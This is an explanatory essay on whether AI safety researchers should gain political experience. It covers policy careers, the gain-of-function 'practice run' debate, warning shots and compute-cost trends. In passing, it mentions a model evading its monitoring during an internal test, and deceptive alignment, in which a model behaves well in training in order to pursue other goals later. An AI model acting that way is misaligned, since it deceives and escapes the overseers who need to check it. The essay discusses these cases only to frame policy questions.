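# Should AI safety researchers gain political experience or take up policy careers?

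## What the question is and who is asked

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Most people in the field do alignment research or AI governance research. Alignment researchers do technical work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Governance researchers study which laws, standards and institutions would reduce the risk. Others in the field are advocates, who try to get specific decision-makers to adopt a specific policy.

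For years, some members of the field have told researchers of both kinds to get political experience. This means practice in campaigns, legislative offices, government, lobbying or elected office, as distinct from studying policy. The field long preferred to keep its distance from politics. The advice ranges from a few weekends of volunteering to a run for Congress. Most of the discussion concerns the United States. In *AI policy in the US government*, the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours expects the federal government to be the most consequential regulator of AI in the world, because it has jurisdiction over the best-known AI companies and key parts of the chip supply chain. Much of the advice therefore assumes American institutions, and parts of it make little sense in the UK or the EU.

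### Three separate questions

People who argue about this advice are often answering different questions. Whether a particular researcher should change careers depends mostly on how good their research is, whether they would last in a legislative office, and who would do either job if they didn't. Two researchers who agree completely about AI can reasonably choose differently because one likes persuading strangers and the other dreads it.

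A researcher who means to stay in research can still ask whether to get some political experience, which is a much smaller commitment than changing careers. Campaigns almost always want volunteers, and a newcomer can start within a few weeks, according to 80,000 Hours' review of electoral careers. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which helps technologists into government, runs a nine-month virtual programme with a mentor and training sessions, though this is closer to instruction about politics than to practice of it (La Follette School, *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)*, 2026). The hope is that political experience will improve the researcher's work. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research*, time in government or on a campaign gives a researcher a sense of how policy work happens and what might be useful to study next.

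Funders and heads of organisations must decide whether to move the field's people and money towards politics. They can do so without moving any researchers, by hiring people who already have years of experience in politics. So someone can think that the field badly needs lobbyists but that no alignment researcher should become one. Conversely, a researcher may be unusually well suited to work in Congress even if the field already has about the right number of people there, though the right number is disputed.

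### The two communities and their working weeks

Technical researchers work at AI companies, universities and nonprofits, and nearly all of them have a quantitative background. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* divides the work into experiments on current models, which require a lot of programming, and theory, which involves proving theorems or building mathematical frameworks for systems that do not exist yet. Nonlinear's *What is it like doing AI safety work?* (February 2023) describes researchers' working weeks through ten interviews. On a day of experiments, Alex Turner spent about six hours coding, one reading, and one or two in conversation. John Wentworth worked through mathematics at a whiteboard while a colleague interrupted him with questions. Ethan Perez described projects that began with a month of brainstorming, followed by one to six months of getting experiments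 to work and a month of final runs and writing. At OpenAI, William Saunders had meetings three days a week, and the company tried to keep the other two free of them.

None of the ten interviewees described meeting a legislator, an official or a lobbyist. Nonlinear warns that the sample was not random, and the interviews were about a year old when they were published, so they predate the coding tools of 2026. But the proportions of solitary work, collaboration and outside contact are probably still roughly right.

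"AI policy" covers very different jobs. Many people in the field are researchers at think tanks and institutes who study which rules would reduce risk, how a government might enforce them, or how fast AI is advancing. Their daily work can look much like a scientist's. Justin Shovelain, one of Nonlinear's ten, ran a group working on AI strategy rather than on models. In a normal week he spent a day reading, a day on paperwork, one or two days in discussion and up to a day and a half thinking alone. 80,000 Hours notes that political skill matters less in jobs that mainly involve dealing with other researchers, so the advice to get political experience is aimed at policy researchers as well as technical ones.

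The staff of advocacy groups are closer to the decisions. The *Policy Analyst* advertisement from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington group, lists duties including following AI progress and the academic literature, summarising proposed bills, and writing memos that prepare colleagues for meetings with members of Congress. In its *Legislative Analyst* advertisement, ARI wants a reputation for trustworthiness and experience of building bipartisan coalitions, and offers $80,000 to $110,000 a year.

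People who work in government largely work to other people's schedules. *A Day in the Life of a TechCongress Fellow* describes the year that Nickelson, a roboticist, spent on the staff of Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico. The Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing or a markup (a session at which members amend a bill) almost every week. For each one the senator planned to attend, she and her colleagues spent two to five days on a briefing memo, which included questions he could ask and a witness could answer within his five minutes. She also drafted bills with offices of both parties and wrote oversight letters. News such as a flood in New Mexico or the theft of $400,000 worth of lobsters from a trucking company could disrupt her day.

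### Policy experts and political experts

Designing a good rule takes policy expertise, which is different from the political expertise needed to get it adopted. Suppose a legislature is considering whether to require AI developers to report serious safety incidents, as California did in its 2025 law SB 53. A policy expert has to decide what counts as an incident, including whether it counts when a model evades its monitoring during an internal test and harms nobody. The expert also has to decide which developers the rule covers, how many days they have to report, which agency receives the reports, and what happens to a company that doesn't report.

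The bill would still need a sponsor. In the US Congress, the political expert would look on the committee with jurisdiction for a majority-party member who has some reason to care. She would ask which of that member's staff had time for the bill, which companies in the member's state would object, and who from the other party might sign on. *The US AI policy landscape*, by 80,000 Hours, explains that stand-alone bills rarely pass, so she would also look for a "must-pass" bill, such as the annual defence authorisation, to carry the text. A researcher could spend a career on the questions in the previous paragraph without learning how to answer these.

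Some jobs demand both technical and political knowledge. 80,000 Hours' *Congressional staffing* opens with Senator Ted Kennedy's estimate that staff now do 95 per cent of the detailed drafting and negotiating of bills. It also describes Julie Chon, who worked in finance for six years before moving into policy and joining the staff of the Senate Banking Committee. After the 2008 financial crisis, she got to know academics and financiers with ideas for preventing another one, and picked two of them to present to senators and staff. Their case for strict regulation of derivatives soon influenced a draft bill, and such regulation became an important part of the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010. Chon needed her finance background to judge the ideas and political judgement to choose who should present them to senators.

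### The main forms of political experience

Much of the practical guidance for this audience comes from 80,000 Hours. It recommends several of these careers, so it has some interest in making them look accessible, and its guidance rests on less evidence than the detail suggests. For its review of congressional staffing, it spoke to four people (a current staffer, a former intern and two senior federal employees) and read a number of books and studies. The Horizon Fellowship, a prominent programme, pays for full-time posts in executive offices, Congress and think tanks. *Want to work on US emerging tech policy?*, a notice on the forum LessWrong, sets out who may apply.

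| Form | Typical length | Entry requirements | What it teaches | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional staff | One to two years of administrative and constituent work, then legislative work | Usually US citizenship and a party; often only a bachelor's degree | How bills move, and whom members trust | 80,000 Hours |
| Civil service | Open-ended; staff stay when administrations change | Citizenship for most posts; a graduate degree helps; some posts need a security clearance | How an agency turns a law into enforceable rules | 80,000 Hours |
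| Fellowship | One to two years at Horizon, plus ten weeks of part-time training | No policy experience; open to citizens and green card holders | The work of the host office, with a mentor | Horizon Fellowship |
| Campaign staff | Months, up to one election cycle | No particular credentials | Organising, fundraising, reading polls, persuading undecided voters | 80,000 Hours |
| Lobbying and advocacy | Open-ended | Relationships, often from earlier work in a legislature | Coalition-building and persuasion | 80,000 Hours |
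| Elected office | Months or years of campaigning, then a fixed term | Citizenship for many offices; money and a tolerance for losing | Bargaining, public scrutiny, voting on issues far from one's own | 80,000 Hours |

There are also shorter ways to try policy work. Several internship programmes listed by the House Democratic Caucus last between eight and fourteen weeks, though a congressional intern can expect to spend much of that time answering phones. A summer fellow in Senator John Hickenlooper's office did more substantive work. In Stanford University's *Technology, National Security, and Public Policy*, the fellow describes giving the senator three-minute briefings and the work of turning sprawling technical papers into concrete recommendations.

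In Congress, staff who work for a single member cover many subjects, while committee staff specialise and write more of the legislation. Committee posts are harder to get, and people commonly reach them from a member's office. In the executive branch, political appointees shape strategy, but they almost always need ties to the party that holds the White House, and they leave with the administration. Career civil servants stay, but 80,000 Hours advises against a junior civil service job as a first step because promotion to an influential post usually takes a long time.

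Newcomers tend to overlook that party affiliation is an entry requirement. Congressional jobs are almost always partisan, and a past donation to one party, or work on one of its campaigns, can be enough to exclude someone from many jobs with the other.

Campaigns most directly teach people to judge what will persuade others, which may be the skill least familiar to researchers. Politically engaged people tend to think a candidate should say whatever they themselves find convincing, a mistake campaign professionals call the pundit's fallacy. 80,000 Hours considers the ability to avoid it rarer than one might expect. Candidates learn this skill too, but even a smaller race can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, most campaigns lose, and many candidates draw no salary while they run. State legislators earn less than $45,000 a year on average, though some of those jobs are officially part-time.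 The median software engineer in the San Francisco Bay Area earned $222,000 in 2020, a figure 80,000 Hours uses as a guide to pay in technical safety work. In recent years, fewer than one in ten members of the US House had a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics.

These details do not all apply to parliamentary systems. In Britain, for example, civil servants prepare most of the bills that become law and ministers introduce them, while a backbench MP has only a handful of staff. A year in an MP's office teaches a good deal about politics, but much less about drafting legislation than a year working for a Senate committee.

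### Timelines, takeoff, warning shots, and why the question is pressing now

People often disagree about political careers because they disagree about AI. Timelines are estimates of when AI able to transform or endanger the world will exist, and a person who expects it in three years has little reason to take a job that needs ten to produce results. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The faster the takeoff, the less time a legislature has to react. A warning shot is a harmful or alarming AI incident, short of catastrophe, that might move governments to act. Political staff use a related term, policy window, for a moment when action suddenly becomes possible. For example, Congress passed new meat safety laws four months after Upton Sinclair published *The Jungle* in 1906, and the PATRIOT Act about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

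In late 2026 several such decisions are close together in the United States. Voters choose the whole House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate in November, and campaigns are one way into congressional jobs. In a poll that 80,000 Hours cites, 65 per cent of Americans said that the government has done too little to regulate AI. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their plans for mitigating catastrophic risks, and New York's RAISE Act followed within months. It is uncertain whether such state laws will last. According to 80,000 Hours, Congress considered a ten-year ban on certain state AI laws in June 2025, and an executive order of December 2025 is meant to weaken them through lawsuits and conditions on federal funding. Openings for researchers continue. Horizon took applications until 30 August for fellows who will start in 2027, according to Binghamton University's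 *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). GovAI, a research institute, spent part of the summer recruiting a chief of staff to build its team, relationships and physical presence in Washington, a post described in its *DC Chief of Staff* notice.

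## The case for practising on an easier political fight

One argument for gaining political experience is that people who want governments to restrict AI should first try to win something easier. In April 2022 a writer on LessWrong proposed regulation as the alternative for anyone who expected alignment research to fail, and put the chance of success above 50 per cent if people seriously tried. The writer planned to reach policymakers eventually by convincing a chain of readers, and lobbying came up only in the comments. In this chain, popular bloggers read LessWrong, the economist Tyler Cowen reads the bloggers, and the journalist Malcolm Gladwell reads Cowen.

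Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and was among the first to argue that AI could kill everyone, replied that the optimists should first get gain-of-function research banned. These experiments make a pathogen more transmissible or more dangerous. Two years into a pandemic that some people blamed on a laboratory leak, he thought this ban would be far easier to win than one on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He argued that the optimists would gain experience to bring to AI if they won, and would give up their "dangerous optimism" sooner if they lost.

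His challenge gives two reasons to practise. A campaign trains the people who run it, and it tests whether governments can adopt this kind of rule at all. Researchers can look up the result of someone else's campaign, but they have to work on one to gain the skills.

One commenter asked whether Yudkowsky had spoken to anyone who had led a successful policy effort. The commenter thought policy would be harder to change in biology than in AI, because the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of America's medical research, had overseen biology for decades and did not like listening to outsiders. AI had no such agency, and officials kept asking what to do, but the experts had no answer or disagreed. The commenter said that measures with broad expert support and little public attention often pass, so AI policy might too if the experts could agree. The commenter's optimism also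 depended on AGI being too expensive for all but a few firms to build.

The reply was stronger in 2022 than it is now. AI is no longer obscure, the companies that build it have a lot to lose, and the White House has taken a side by trying to weaken state AI laws.

Sceptics in the thread pointed to the last time the US government restricted gain-of-function research, when it paused federal funding in 2014 and lifted the pause about three years later. One commenter said that Ralph Baric, a prominent coronavirus researcher, at first feared for his work, but the NIH decided that it did not count as gain-of-function research and kept funding it. AI companies could presumably avoid restrictions in a similar way by renaming their projects. Another sceptic thought that special interests usually beat the public on such questions because they care much more about the outcome. Someone else replied that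 smoking bans did eventually come, but this was about fifty years after scientists had shown that cigarettes cause cancer, which is too slow to reassure anyone who expects advanced AI soon.

### What advocates might learn

*Gain of Function Ban as Practice-Run/Learning for relevant AI Bans*, a comment on a related LessWrong post, sets out the case for practice in more detail. Advocates might pick up skills that carry over to AI. Even if they didn't, they might at least learn from repeated failures what doesn't work. Mistakes would also do less harm. A clumsy attempt to regulate AI could put the industry on its guard, or give one party a reputation as the anti-AI party and so push the other into opposing regulation. Starting with virology would probably avoid both risks.

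The commenter had heard only vague talk of such a plan, and seemed to remember that leading biosecurity specialists were not focused on a ban because they saw easier ways to make progress. Those specialists may not have considered how campaigning for a ban could serve as practice for AI. If AI is a much greater danger, that practice could matter more than the ban's benefits to biosecurity. But this holds only if a ban is achievable and the campaign is useful practice, and the commenter noted that smart people disagreed about both.

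Some of the skills surely transfer. An advocate who has found a sponsor for one bill, counted the votes and answered hostile experts will do it better the second time. But contacts at the NIH and on the health committees are much less useful in a fight over AI. The government's leverage also differs. It funds a lot of the virology in question and can stop, whereas private investors fund most frontier AI, so a legislature would have to regulate companies that don't need its money.

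Another problem is that the stakes are lower only from the point of view of AI safety. A US government employee who works on oversight of risky biological research has warned newcomers that many virologists regard most biomedical research as a gain or loss of function of some kind, so they immediately stop listening to anyone who proposes to ban it all. The employee thought a total ban would do more harm than good, and described scientists who had received death threats and were afraid to speak publicly. If AI researchers had arrived with a simple demand for a ban, partly for practice, biosecurity specialists would have had to repair the damage.

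The same employee learned the kind of lesson that practice is meant to teach. The employee criticised the government's "dual-use regulations" in front of someone who had written the rules, and found out that they were policies, not regulations. The mistake was small, but it could have ended a useful relationship.

### From failure on an easy case to failure on a hard one

People who doubt that governments will restrict AI have mostly used gain-of-function research as their test case. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, asked how a demonstration of AI's capabilities was supposed to unite the world's governments to prevent dangerous AI when they had not banned gain-of-function research. Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, made the argument at greater length in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (October 2022).

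In early 2021 Soares was telling effective altruists, whose movement has supplied AI safety with many of its people and much of its money, to do all they could to make governments sane about biological risk. He called it a practice run for AI. A pandemic had just killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, so governments had already received a warning shot. Few people gained from dangerous experiments on pathogens, and governments often funded them. AI, by contrast, had enormous economic forces behind it, and the argument that it would end in catastrophe was more abstract. He reasoned that if governments could not coordinate on pathogens, they would not coordinate on AI. By October 2022 he thought the effort had achieved "approximately nothing".

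Soares considered two objections to his conclusion. The first was that AI might need only modest and imprecise help from governments, a view he said he didn't really understand. He had more sympathy for the second, that the advisers had been too junior and would have more influence in twenty years. But he wrote that anyone relying on it had to explain why the voices of reason would be so much more effective in 2041 than they had been in 2021.

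Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum asked what the valiant effort had consisted of, since nobody had listed any campaigns. One had worked on policy in Britain during the pandemic and came away thinking that influence was easy and neglected. Another described how $30 billion for pandemic preparedness had dropped out of President Biden's Build Back Better bill. The funding's supporters had good enough connections in the administration to get it onto the agenda, but not enough power or grassroots support to keep it there. A third pointed out that experienced activists expect a major reform to take six to ten years and to fail several times on the way. Soares was judging his practice run after less than two years, whereas the philanthropy Arnold Ventures spent eight years and $100 million on a campaign that helped win Medicare the power to negotiate drug prices.

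On LessWrong, the commenter LawrenceC added that effective altruists working on biological risk were mostly not trying to stop gain-of-function research. This fits the recollection in the comment about practice runs. It also makes the test much weaker, because a campaign that hardly anyone fought provides little evidence of whether governments would have given way.

Daniel Kokotajlo, then an AI forecaster, objected to the inference, arguing that a government can be competent at one thing and incompetent at another, even when the thing it does well is objectively harder. He therefore kept some hope, perhaps 10 per cent, that governments would act sensibly on AI. He asked for examples, and a commenter called Mau offered nuclear non-proliferation. States have had far stronger reasons to want nuclear weapons than to want gain-of-function research, yet the weapons have spread very slowly. LawrenceC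 agreed that non-proliferation was probably the harder task, but replied that the United States and the Soviet Union had wanted to stop the spread and could put pressure on the smaller states that depended on them for protection. Mau answered that an alarming enough AI incident might give the United States and China a similar motive.

I think Mau's example refutes the strict claim that a government that fails at an easy task must fail at every harder one. It is weaker evidence that AI is like nuclear weapons. Another commenter recalled that Anders Sandberg had concluded from his research, roughly, that things are easy to ban when nobody really wants them. Chemical weapons had limited military use, and manufacturers could replace the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. But AI makes money, and a great many people want it.

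The US restrictions on sales of advanced AI chips to China, announced the day after Soares's post appeared, may be a better counterexample. A commenter on Wentworth's argument thought they settled the matter, since the US government had done nothing on that scale about gain-of-function research. The restrictions show that governments will take costly action over AI. But their aim was to stay ahead of China, so they are weak evidence that the US government would slow down its own companies.

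Soares's defenders read the COVID evidence more modestly. They thought AGI would be harder to handle than anything governments had handled before, so advocates would need to get at least one government to perform better than any government ever had. They saw the pandemic as probably the best chance anyone would get to test whether advocates could do that.

Others thought Soares had misjudged how a warning shot could help. Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah, both alignment researchers, mainly hoped that one would change the behaviour of AI companies. Eli Lifland, a forecaster, roughly estimated a 75 per cent chance of at least one warning shot, a 50 per cent chance that the field would have a good plan ready, a 35 per cent chance that it would have the influence to get the plan carried out, and a 5 per cent chance that the plan would then turn disaster into a good outcome. Multiplied together, these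 give about 0.66 per cent, which he considered high for a single way of reducing AI risk. Political experience is most relevant to the 35 per cent estimate. Doubling that estimate would double the total, though Lifland thought at the time that the field lacked good plans more than it lacked influence.

The disagreement has continued. *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, again uses COVID and gain-of-function research to argue that humanity might barely respond to a clear warning, or might respond disastrously. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* tries to identify incidents that would move a society to act, looking for ones that come early enough, make an impression, happen suddenly and surprise people. *Preparing for a warning shot* finds such incidents more plausible than early AI safety arguments assumed,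 and says that almost nobody is planning how to respond to one. Someone who has worked in a legislature would be useful for that, because the chance to change policy can pass before a newcomer has learned which committee to contact.

### How much one campaign can show

A calculation with invented numbers helps show what the two sides disagree about. Suppose an advocate thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that strong AI policy is feasible. She runs a practice campaign on another issue, which she thinks has a 60 per cent chance of winning if strong AI policy is feasible and a 20 per cent chance if it isn't.

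Before the campaign, the chance that AI policy is feasible and she wins is 0.30 × 0.60, or 18 per cent. The chance that it is not feasible and she wins anyway is 0.70 × 0.20, or 14 per cent. Her total chance of winning is therefore 32 per cent. If she wins, her estimate that AI policy is feasible rises from 30 per cent to 18/32, or 56 per cent. If she loses, it falls to 12/68, or 18 per cent.

The result depends heavily on the two assumed rates of success:

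| Assumption about the practice campaign | Wins if AI policy is feasible | Wins if it is not | Estimate after a win | Estimate after a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two fights are fairly alike | 60% | 20% | 56% | 18% |
| The two fights have little in common | 45% | 35% | 36% | 27% |
| The practice fight is much easier | 95% | 50% | 45% | 4% |
| Hardly anyone works on the campaign | 10% | 5% | 46% | 29% |

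Soares and Wentworth reason as if the third row were true, with a government able to regulate AI almost certain to have banned gain-of-function research as well. In that case, a loss sharply lowers the estimated chance that the government can regulate AI. Kokotajlo objects that competence varies too much between subjects for the 95 per cent to be right, which moves the case towards the second row. The readers who asked what campaigns anyone had run were in effect proposing the fourth row, where a loss barely changes the estimate because the campaign was likely to lose anyway.

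So a practice campaign is a good test only if its organisers try hard and the two fights are alike in the ways that decide the outcome, such as who pays for the activity, who profits from it and whether the parties have taken sides. These conditions don't affect the campaign's value as training. The advocate in the second row learns almost nothing about whether AI policy is feasible, but she may still learn how to run a campaign.

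### What happened to gain-of-function research

The United States has since restricted the gain-of-function research that Yudkowsky told the optimists to get banned. In May 2024, after years of technical argument in journals and government agencies, the Biden administration released a framework meant to balance the research's risks against its benefits. According to The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate*, agencies had only begun to put it into effect when Donald Trump won his second term. He, his health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and his nominee to run the NIH, Jay Bhattacharya, were ready to go much further.

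In December 2024, 15 scientific societies, universities and other bodies resisted by asking the leaders of the congressional appropriations committees to remove the words "gain-of-function research" from the coming year's spending bills, as the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson describes in *Crossing the line*. But on 5 May 2025 Trump signed an executive order that ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China and in other countries without adequate oversight. The order also required agencies to suspend such funding at home until a new policy was ready. The White House science office missed the 120-day deadline for writing that policy.

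The order is probably not a lasting ban, since it applies mainly to work that the government pays for and a later president could revoke it. It is also unclear how much the order had changed laboratory work by late 2026. Much depends on how officials interpret its definition of dangerous research, which covers experiments that could cause "significant societal consequences", a phrase that Wain-Hobson discusses in *Biosomething*. Officials made a similar decision during the earlier pause, which let Baric continue his work.

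In *Caring, the problem within*, Wain-Hobson writes that the problem took 13 years to solve, and that progress came from "a most unexpected quarter", an order from Trump after a change of leadership at the NIH. He writes for Biosafety Now, which campaigns against this research, so he has reason to treat the order as a breakthrough. But he also says that Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia have not followed. He does not credit AI safety with any role, and it is unclear whether anyone from the field contributed.

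All this makes Soares's evidence from 2022 look weaker. He took the lack of progress as a sign of what governments cannot do, but less than three years later the US government did much of it. He could fairly answer that he had asked for global coordination, which has not happened. He could also say that the US government acted because an election brought critics of the research to power, and that expert advice had little to do with it. The precedent is mixed for AI policy because it suggests that a determined White House can quickly override a scientific profession, but also that years of careful argument may matter less than who wins the next election. AI companies also have far more money to spend on elections than virologists do.

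By doing the work, biosafety campaigners and some of Trump's appointees learned what it takes to get the NIH to act. An alignment researcher who followed the story in the news has a slightly better idea of what is possible, but no better idea of how to achieve it.

### Whether small wins build influence

A campaign might also change how much influence its organisers have afterwards. Hubinger argued in *AI coordination needs clear wins* (2022) that using influence successfully brings more of it, because people who see this happen come to regard whoever did it as able to get things done. A failure has the opposite effect. He thought many people were mistaken to save their influence for the moment when it matters most. The field should therefore start with small, clear successes and work up to larger ones.

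Hubinger's subject was cooperation between AI companies, and his first proposal was small. He wanted Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic to commit to looking for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training in order to pursue some other goal later. A reader noticed that he had not asked the companies to make the commitment very public. An outside group can build a reputation for winning only if other people can see that it won, and if the three companies simply announce a new practice, nobody learns that the group persuaded them.

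Hubinger cited US presidents as evidence, calling it "fairly well-established" that success in Congress leads to more success, higher approval and long-term gains for the president's party. Political science supports part of this. Richard Neustadt argued in *Presidential Power* (1960) that people in Washington watch a president's record and use it to decide how hard to resist him, which is close to Hubinger's mechanism. But Paul Light found in *The President's Agenda* (1982) that presidents tend to lose influence as their term goes on, and advised them to move early. George Edwards concluded in *At the Margins* (1989) that the number of seats a president's party holds matters more than his skill or popularity. A president with a large majority will win both early and later votes, even if the early wins contribute nothing to the later ones.

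The claim about long-term gains for the party is the weakest, because a legislative victory can also motivate its opponents. Barack Obama signed his health care law in March 2010, and that November the Democrats lost 63 seats in the House.

What holds for presidents may also not hold for a small advocacy group. The whole country watches a president, while most members of Congress will never hear that a group got one clause into a bill. But the few who worked on the clause may remember, and their opinions are probably the ones the group needs. A defeat is also not always as damaging as Hubinger feared. California's governor vetoed state senator Scott Wiener's AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but signed Wiener's narrower SB 53 a year later. Despite these objections, a modest version of Hubinger's advice still holds. An advocate choosing between two useful proposals should usually start with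 the one more likely to pass.

### Practising before the 2028 election

Jesse Richardson applied the idea of practice to elections in March 2025. Someone had suggested that a candidate run for president in 2028 on a platform of preventing AI from killing everyone, ideally alongside candidates for Congress from both parties. Richardson thought this was unlikely to work but worth exploring. He worried that if supporters waited until the presidential race began in 2027, their first serious attempt at electoral politics would be the one that had to succeed. He expected AI to transform the world before 2033, so they might not get a second chance.

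Richardson listed what people in ordinary party politics know about their own side that people in AI safety did not know about theirs. They know who their base is, who the swing voters are, which groups and institutions they most need, and roughly how much support they can realistically aim for. They know which messages work, on which issues voters trust them, which of their people voters like and why, and how their kind of politics tends to go wrong. They can also guess how their opponents would answer the same questions, and use that against them. Richardson doubted that anyone could answer these questions by thinking alone. He recommended an electoral campaign or a public lobbying effort, called SB 1047 a good start, and suggested the 2026 midterms or elections abroad as the next step. Groups on both sides of the AI regulation debate did spend money in the 2026 primaries.

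He may have overstated how much only a campaign can teach. Polls and message tests can identify persuadable voters and compare slogans for much less than the cost of a race. They are worse at showing how a message holds up after a month of hostile advertising, or whether a candidate who impresses researchers can win over retired teachers, so someone has to run to find out. Even then, one race is a poor test of the wider cause, because the result also depends on the district, the opponent and the national mood.

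A researcher who volunteers for a few weekends will not be able to answer most of Richardson's questions either. Volunteers who knock on doors learn how strangers react to an argument, which is worth knowing, but the candidate and senior staff are the ones who see the private polling, deal with donors and decide how to answer an attack. Reaching that level takes months of full-time work, and probably more than one campaign.

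Advocates can also practise by working on AI policy in a smaller country. In the 2022 thread that prompted Yudkowsky's challenge, a member of a Dutch nonprofit less than a year old described its attempt to warn the public about extinction from AI. The founders had no public profile and, until shortly before, no outside funding, so they hired a former journalist and member of parliament to advise them on the media. Leading newspapers printed four of their six opinion articles, and the group got a meeting with the chair of the parliamentary committee on digital affairs. It got that meeting by hiring someone with political experience, without waiting for its founders to acquire it. These results are self-reported, and the group had not changed any law.

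## How models of AI risk change which policies look feasible

Two people can agree about how Congress works and still disagree about whether AI policy is feasible, meaning that governments are likely to adopt it and enforce it well enough to work. Much of the disagreement comes from their risk models, which are their views on how AI could cause catastrophe, how hard alignment is, and how soon and how fast dangerous systems will arrive. One may think that preventing catastrophe requires a few American companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, while the other may think it requires every government in the world to stop the same research for decades.

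### What dangerous AI costs to build

In the 2022 thread where Yudkowsky told the optimists to start with gain-of-function research, a sceptic doubted that anyone could write a law against AGI. The sceptic argued that an office that approved programs before anyone ran them would antagonize the whole tech industry and struggle to hire people who could tell AGI code from other code. A law that relied on lawyers to find violations, as American financial regulation does, would mostly catch people who worked in public. The sceptic also expected companies to move to any country that declined to join in.

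The commenter who challenged Yudkowsky conceded that simply announcing a ban would be incoherent, but thought AGI would be much easier to oversee than finance. If a project cost more than $1 billion and needed an unusual company culture, there might be fewer than 20 such firms in the Western world, each with relatively few activities for a regulator to watch. As direct competitors, they would lobby for light rules but also report any rival that cheated.

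The sceptic agreed that policy looked better the more computing power AGI needed. A rule that made companies ask permission to use more than a set amount of computing power seemed more workable than one that depended on defining AGI. Both worried about secret government supercomputers and projects that pool thousands of ordinary machines. The optimist admitted that regulation would need some luck. If AGI took less than $100 million of computing power, and as many people could build it as can run a hedge fund, policy probably wouldn't help much.

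The two largely agreed on what would make regulation workable. Unfortunately, the cost of a given capability falls every year. Suppose a dangerous system costs $1 billion when it first becomes possible. If better algorithms alone cut that cost threefold a year, it falls to about $12 million in four years. If they cut it sixfold a year, it falls to about $770,000 in the same time.

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, discusses restraining AI development in an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He uses an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every 8 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The table shows what this would mean for a $1 billion project, and for a rival with less compute that keeps working while the leader pauses.

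| Compute needed halves every | Yearly fall in cost | Cost of the project after four years | Rival with 10% of the leader's compute catches up in | Rival with 1% catches up in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 5.3-fold | $1.3 million | 17 months | 33 months |
| 8 months | 2.8-fold | $16 million | 27 months | 53 months |
| 14 months | 1.8-fold | $93 million | 47 months | 93 months |

Even at the slowest rate, the project's cost falls below the optimist's $100 million within four years. If the first dangerous system cost $10 billion instead of $1 billion, regulators would gain only the time it takes costs to fall tenfold, which is 27 months on the central estimate.

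The trend may not hold. Ho and colleagues measured how well language models predicted text between 2012 and 2023, which does not directly measure how dangerous a model is. Carlsmith also expects progress to slow during a pause that restricts compute, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms, though he adds that automated AI research could speed progress up. Cheaper chips would lower the cost further.

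Other comparisons suggest that restrictions work only for a limited time. Helen Toner writes in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that a model that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. This doesn't mean that a hobbyist could have built the model, because running a finished model takes much less computing power than training one.

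A law that covers only projects above a fixed amount of compute will therefore miss more projects with a given capability every year. To keep covering them, the threshold would have to fall by nearly two-thirds a year on the central estimate. Congress is unlikely to rewrite a statute that often, so the original bill would have to let an agency lower the threshold. An AI researcher can estimate how fast it should fall, but someone who has worked on a congressional committee is more likely to know how much discretion its members will give an agency.

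### How hard alignment is

If customers refuse to buy models that disobey them, and companies can fix the disobedience, the government may need to do little more than require disclosure. If alignment takes expensive work that companies would rather skip, the government has to make them do it, perhaps through liability for accidents or licences that depend on safety tests. But if nobody knows how to align a system much smarter than people, no company can meet a safety standard for such a system, and the only useful rule would be a ban on building it.

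Opposition grows as the rules get stricter. Disclosure takes some staff time and causes a company some embarrassment, while a ban on more capable models threatens the plans of every leading AI company and of the firms that sell them chips. The case for a strict rule also depends more heavily on a technical claim that experts dispute. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In their experience, many of the scholars who opposed California's AI safety bill in 2024 did so because they didn't share its assumptions about risk, and without those assumptions they found the case for government power unconvincing.

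People who think alignment is very hard need the strictest laws, but they can justify such laws only by convincing legislators of the most disputed part of their risk model.

### How much time governments have to react

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades because, even when researchers improve AI quickly, businesses have to build products, reorganise work and satisfy existing regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with electricity, which took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity statistics because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around the production line. If AI spreads at a similar speed, governments can often wait to see which harms appear before responding, as financial regulators did when they introduced new curbs on automated trading after the Flash Crash of 2010.

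If takeoff lasts a few months, a government that waits for harm before regulating will act too late. Congress can pass a law within weeks of a shock, but an agency still has to write the rules and hire people to enforce them. Anyone who expects a fast takeoff therefore wants the rules in force beforehand. Legislators would have to regulate companies based on a forecast, before those companies had caused the harm.

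In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor explain why they find such laws hard to justify. They call a measure more "extraordinary" the more it restricts people before harm has occurred, burdens people not directly responsible, and bypasses normal lawmaking. A law written for a fast takeoff almost always restricts people before harm has occurred. But a government that put off writing one might end up using emergency powers, which would bypass normal lawmaking.

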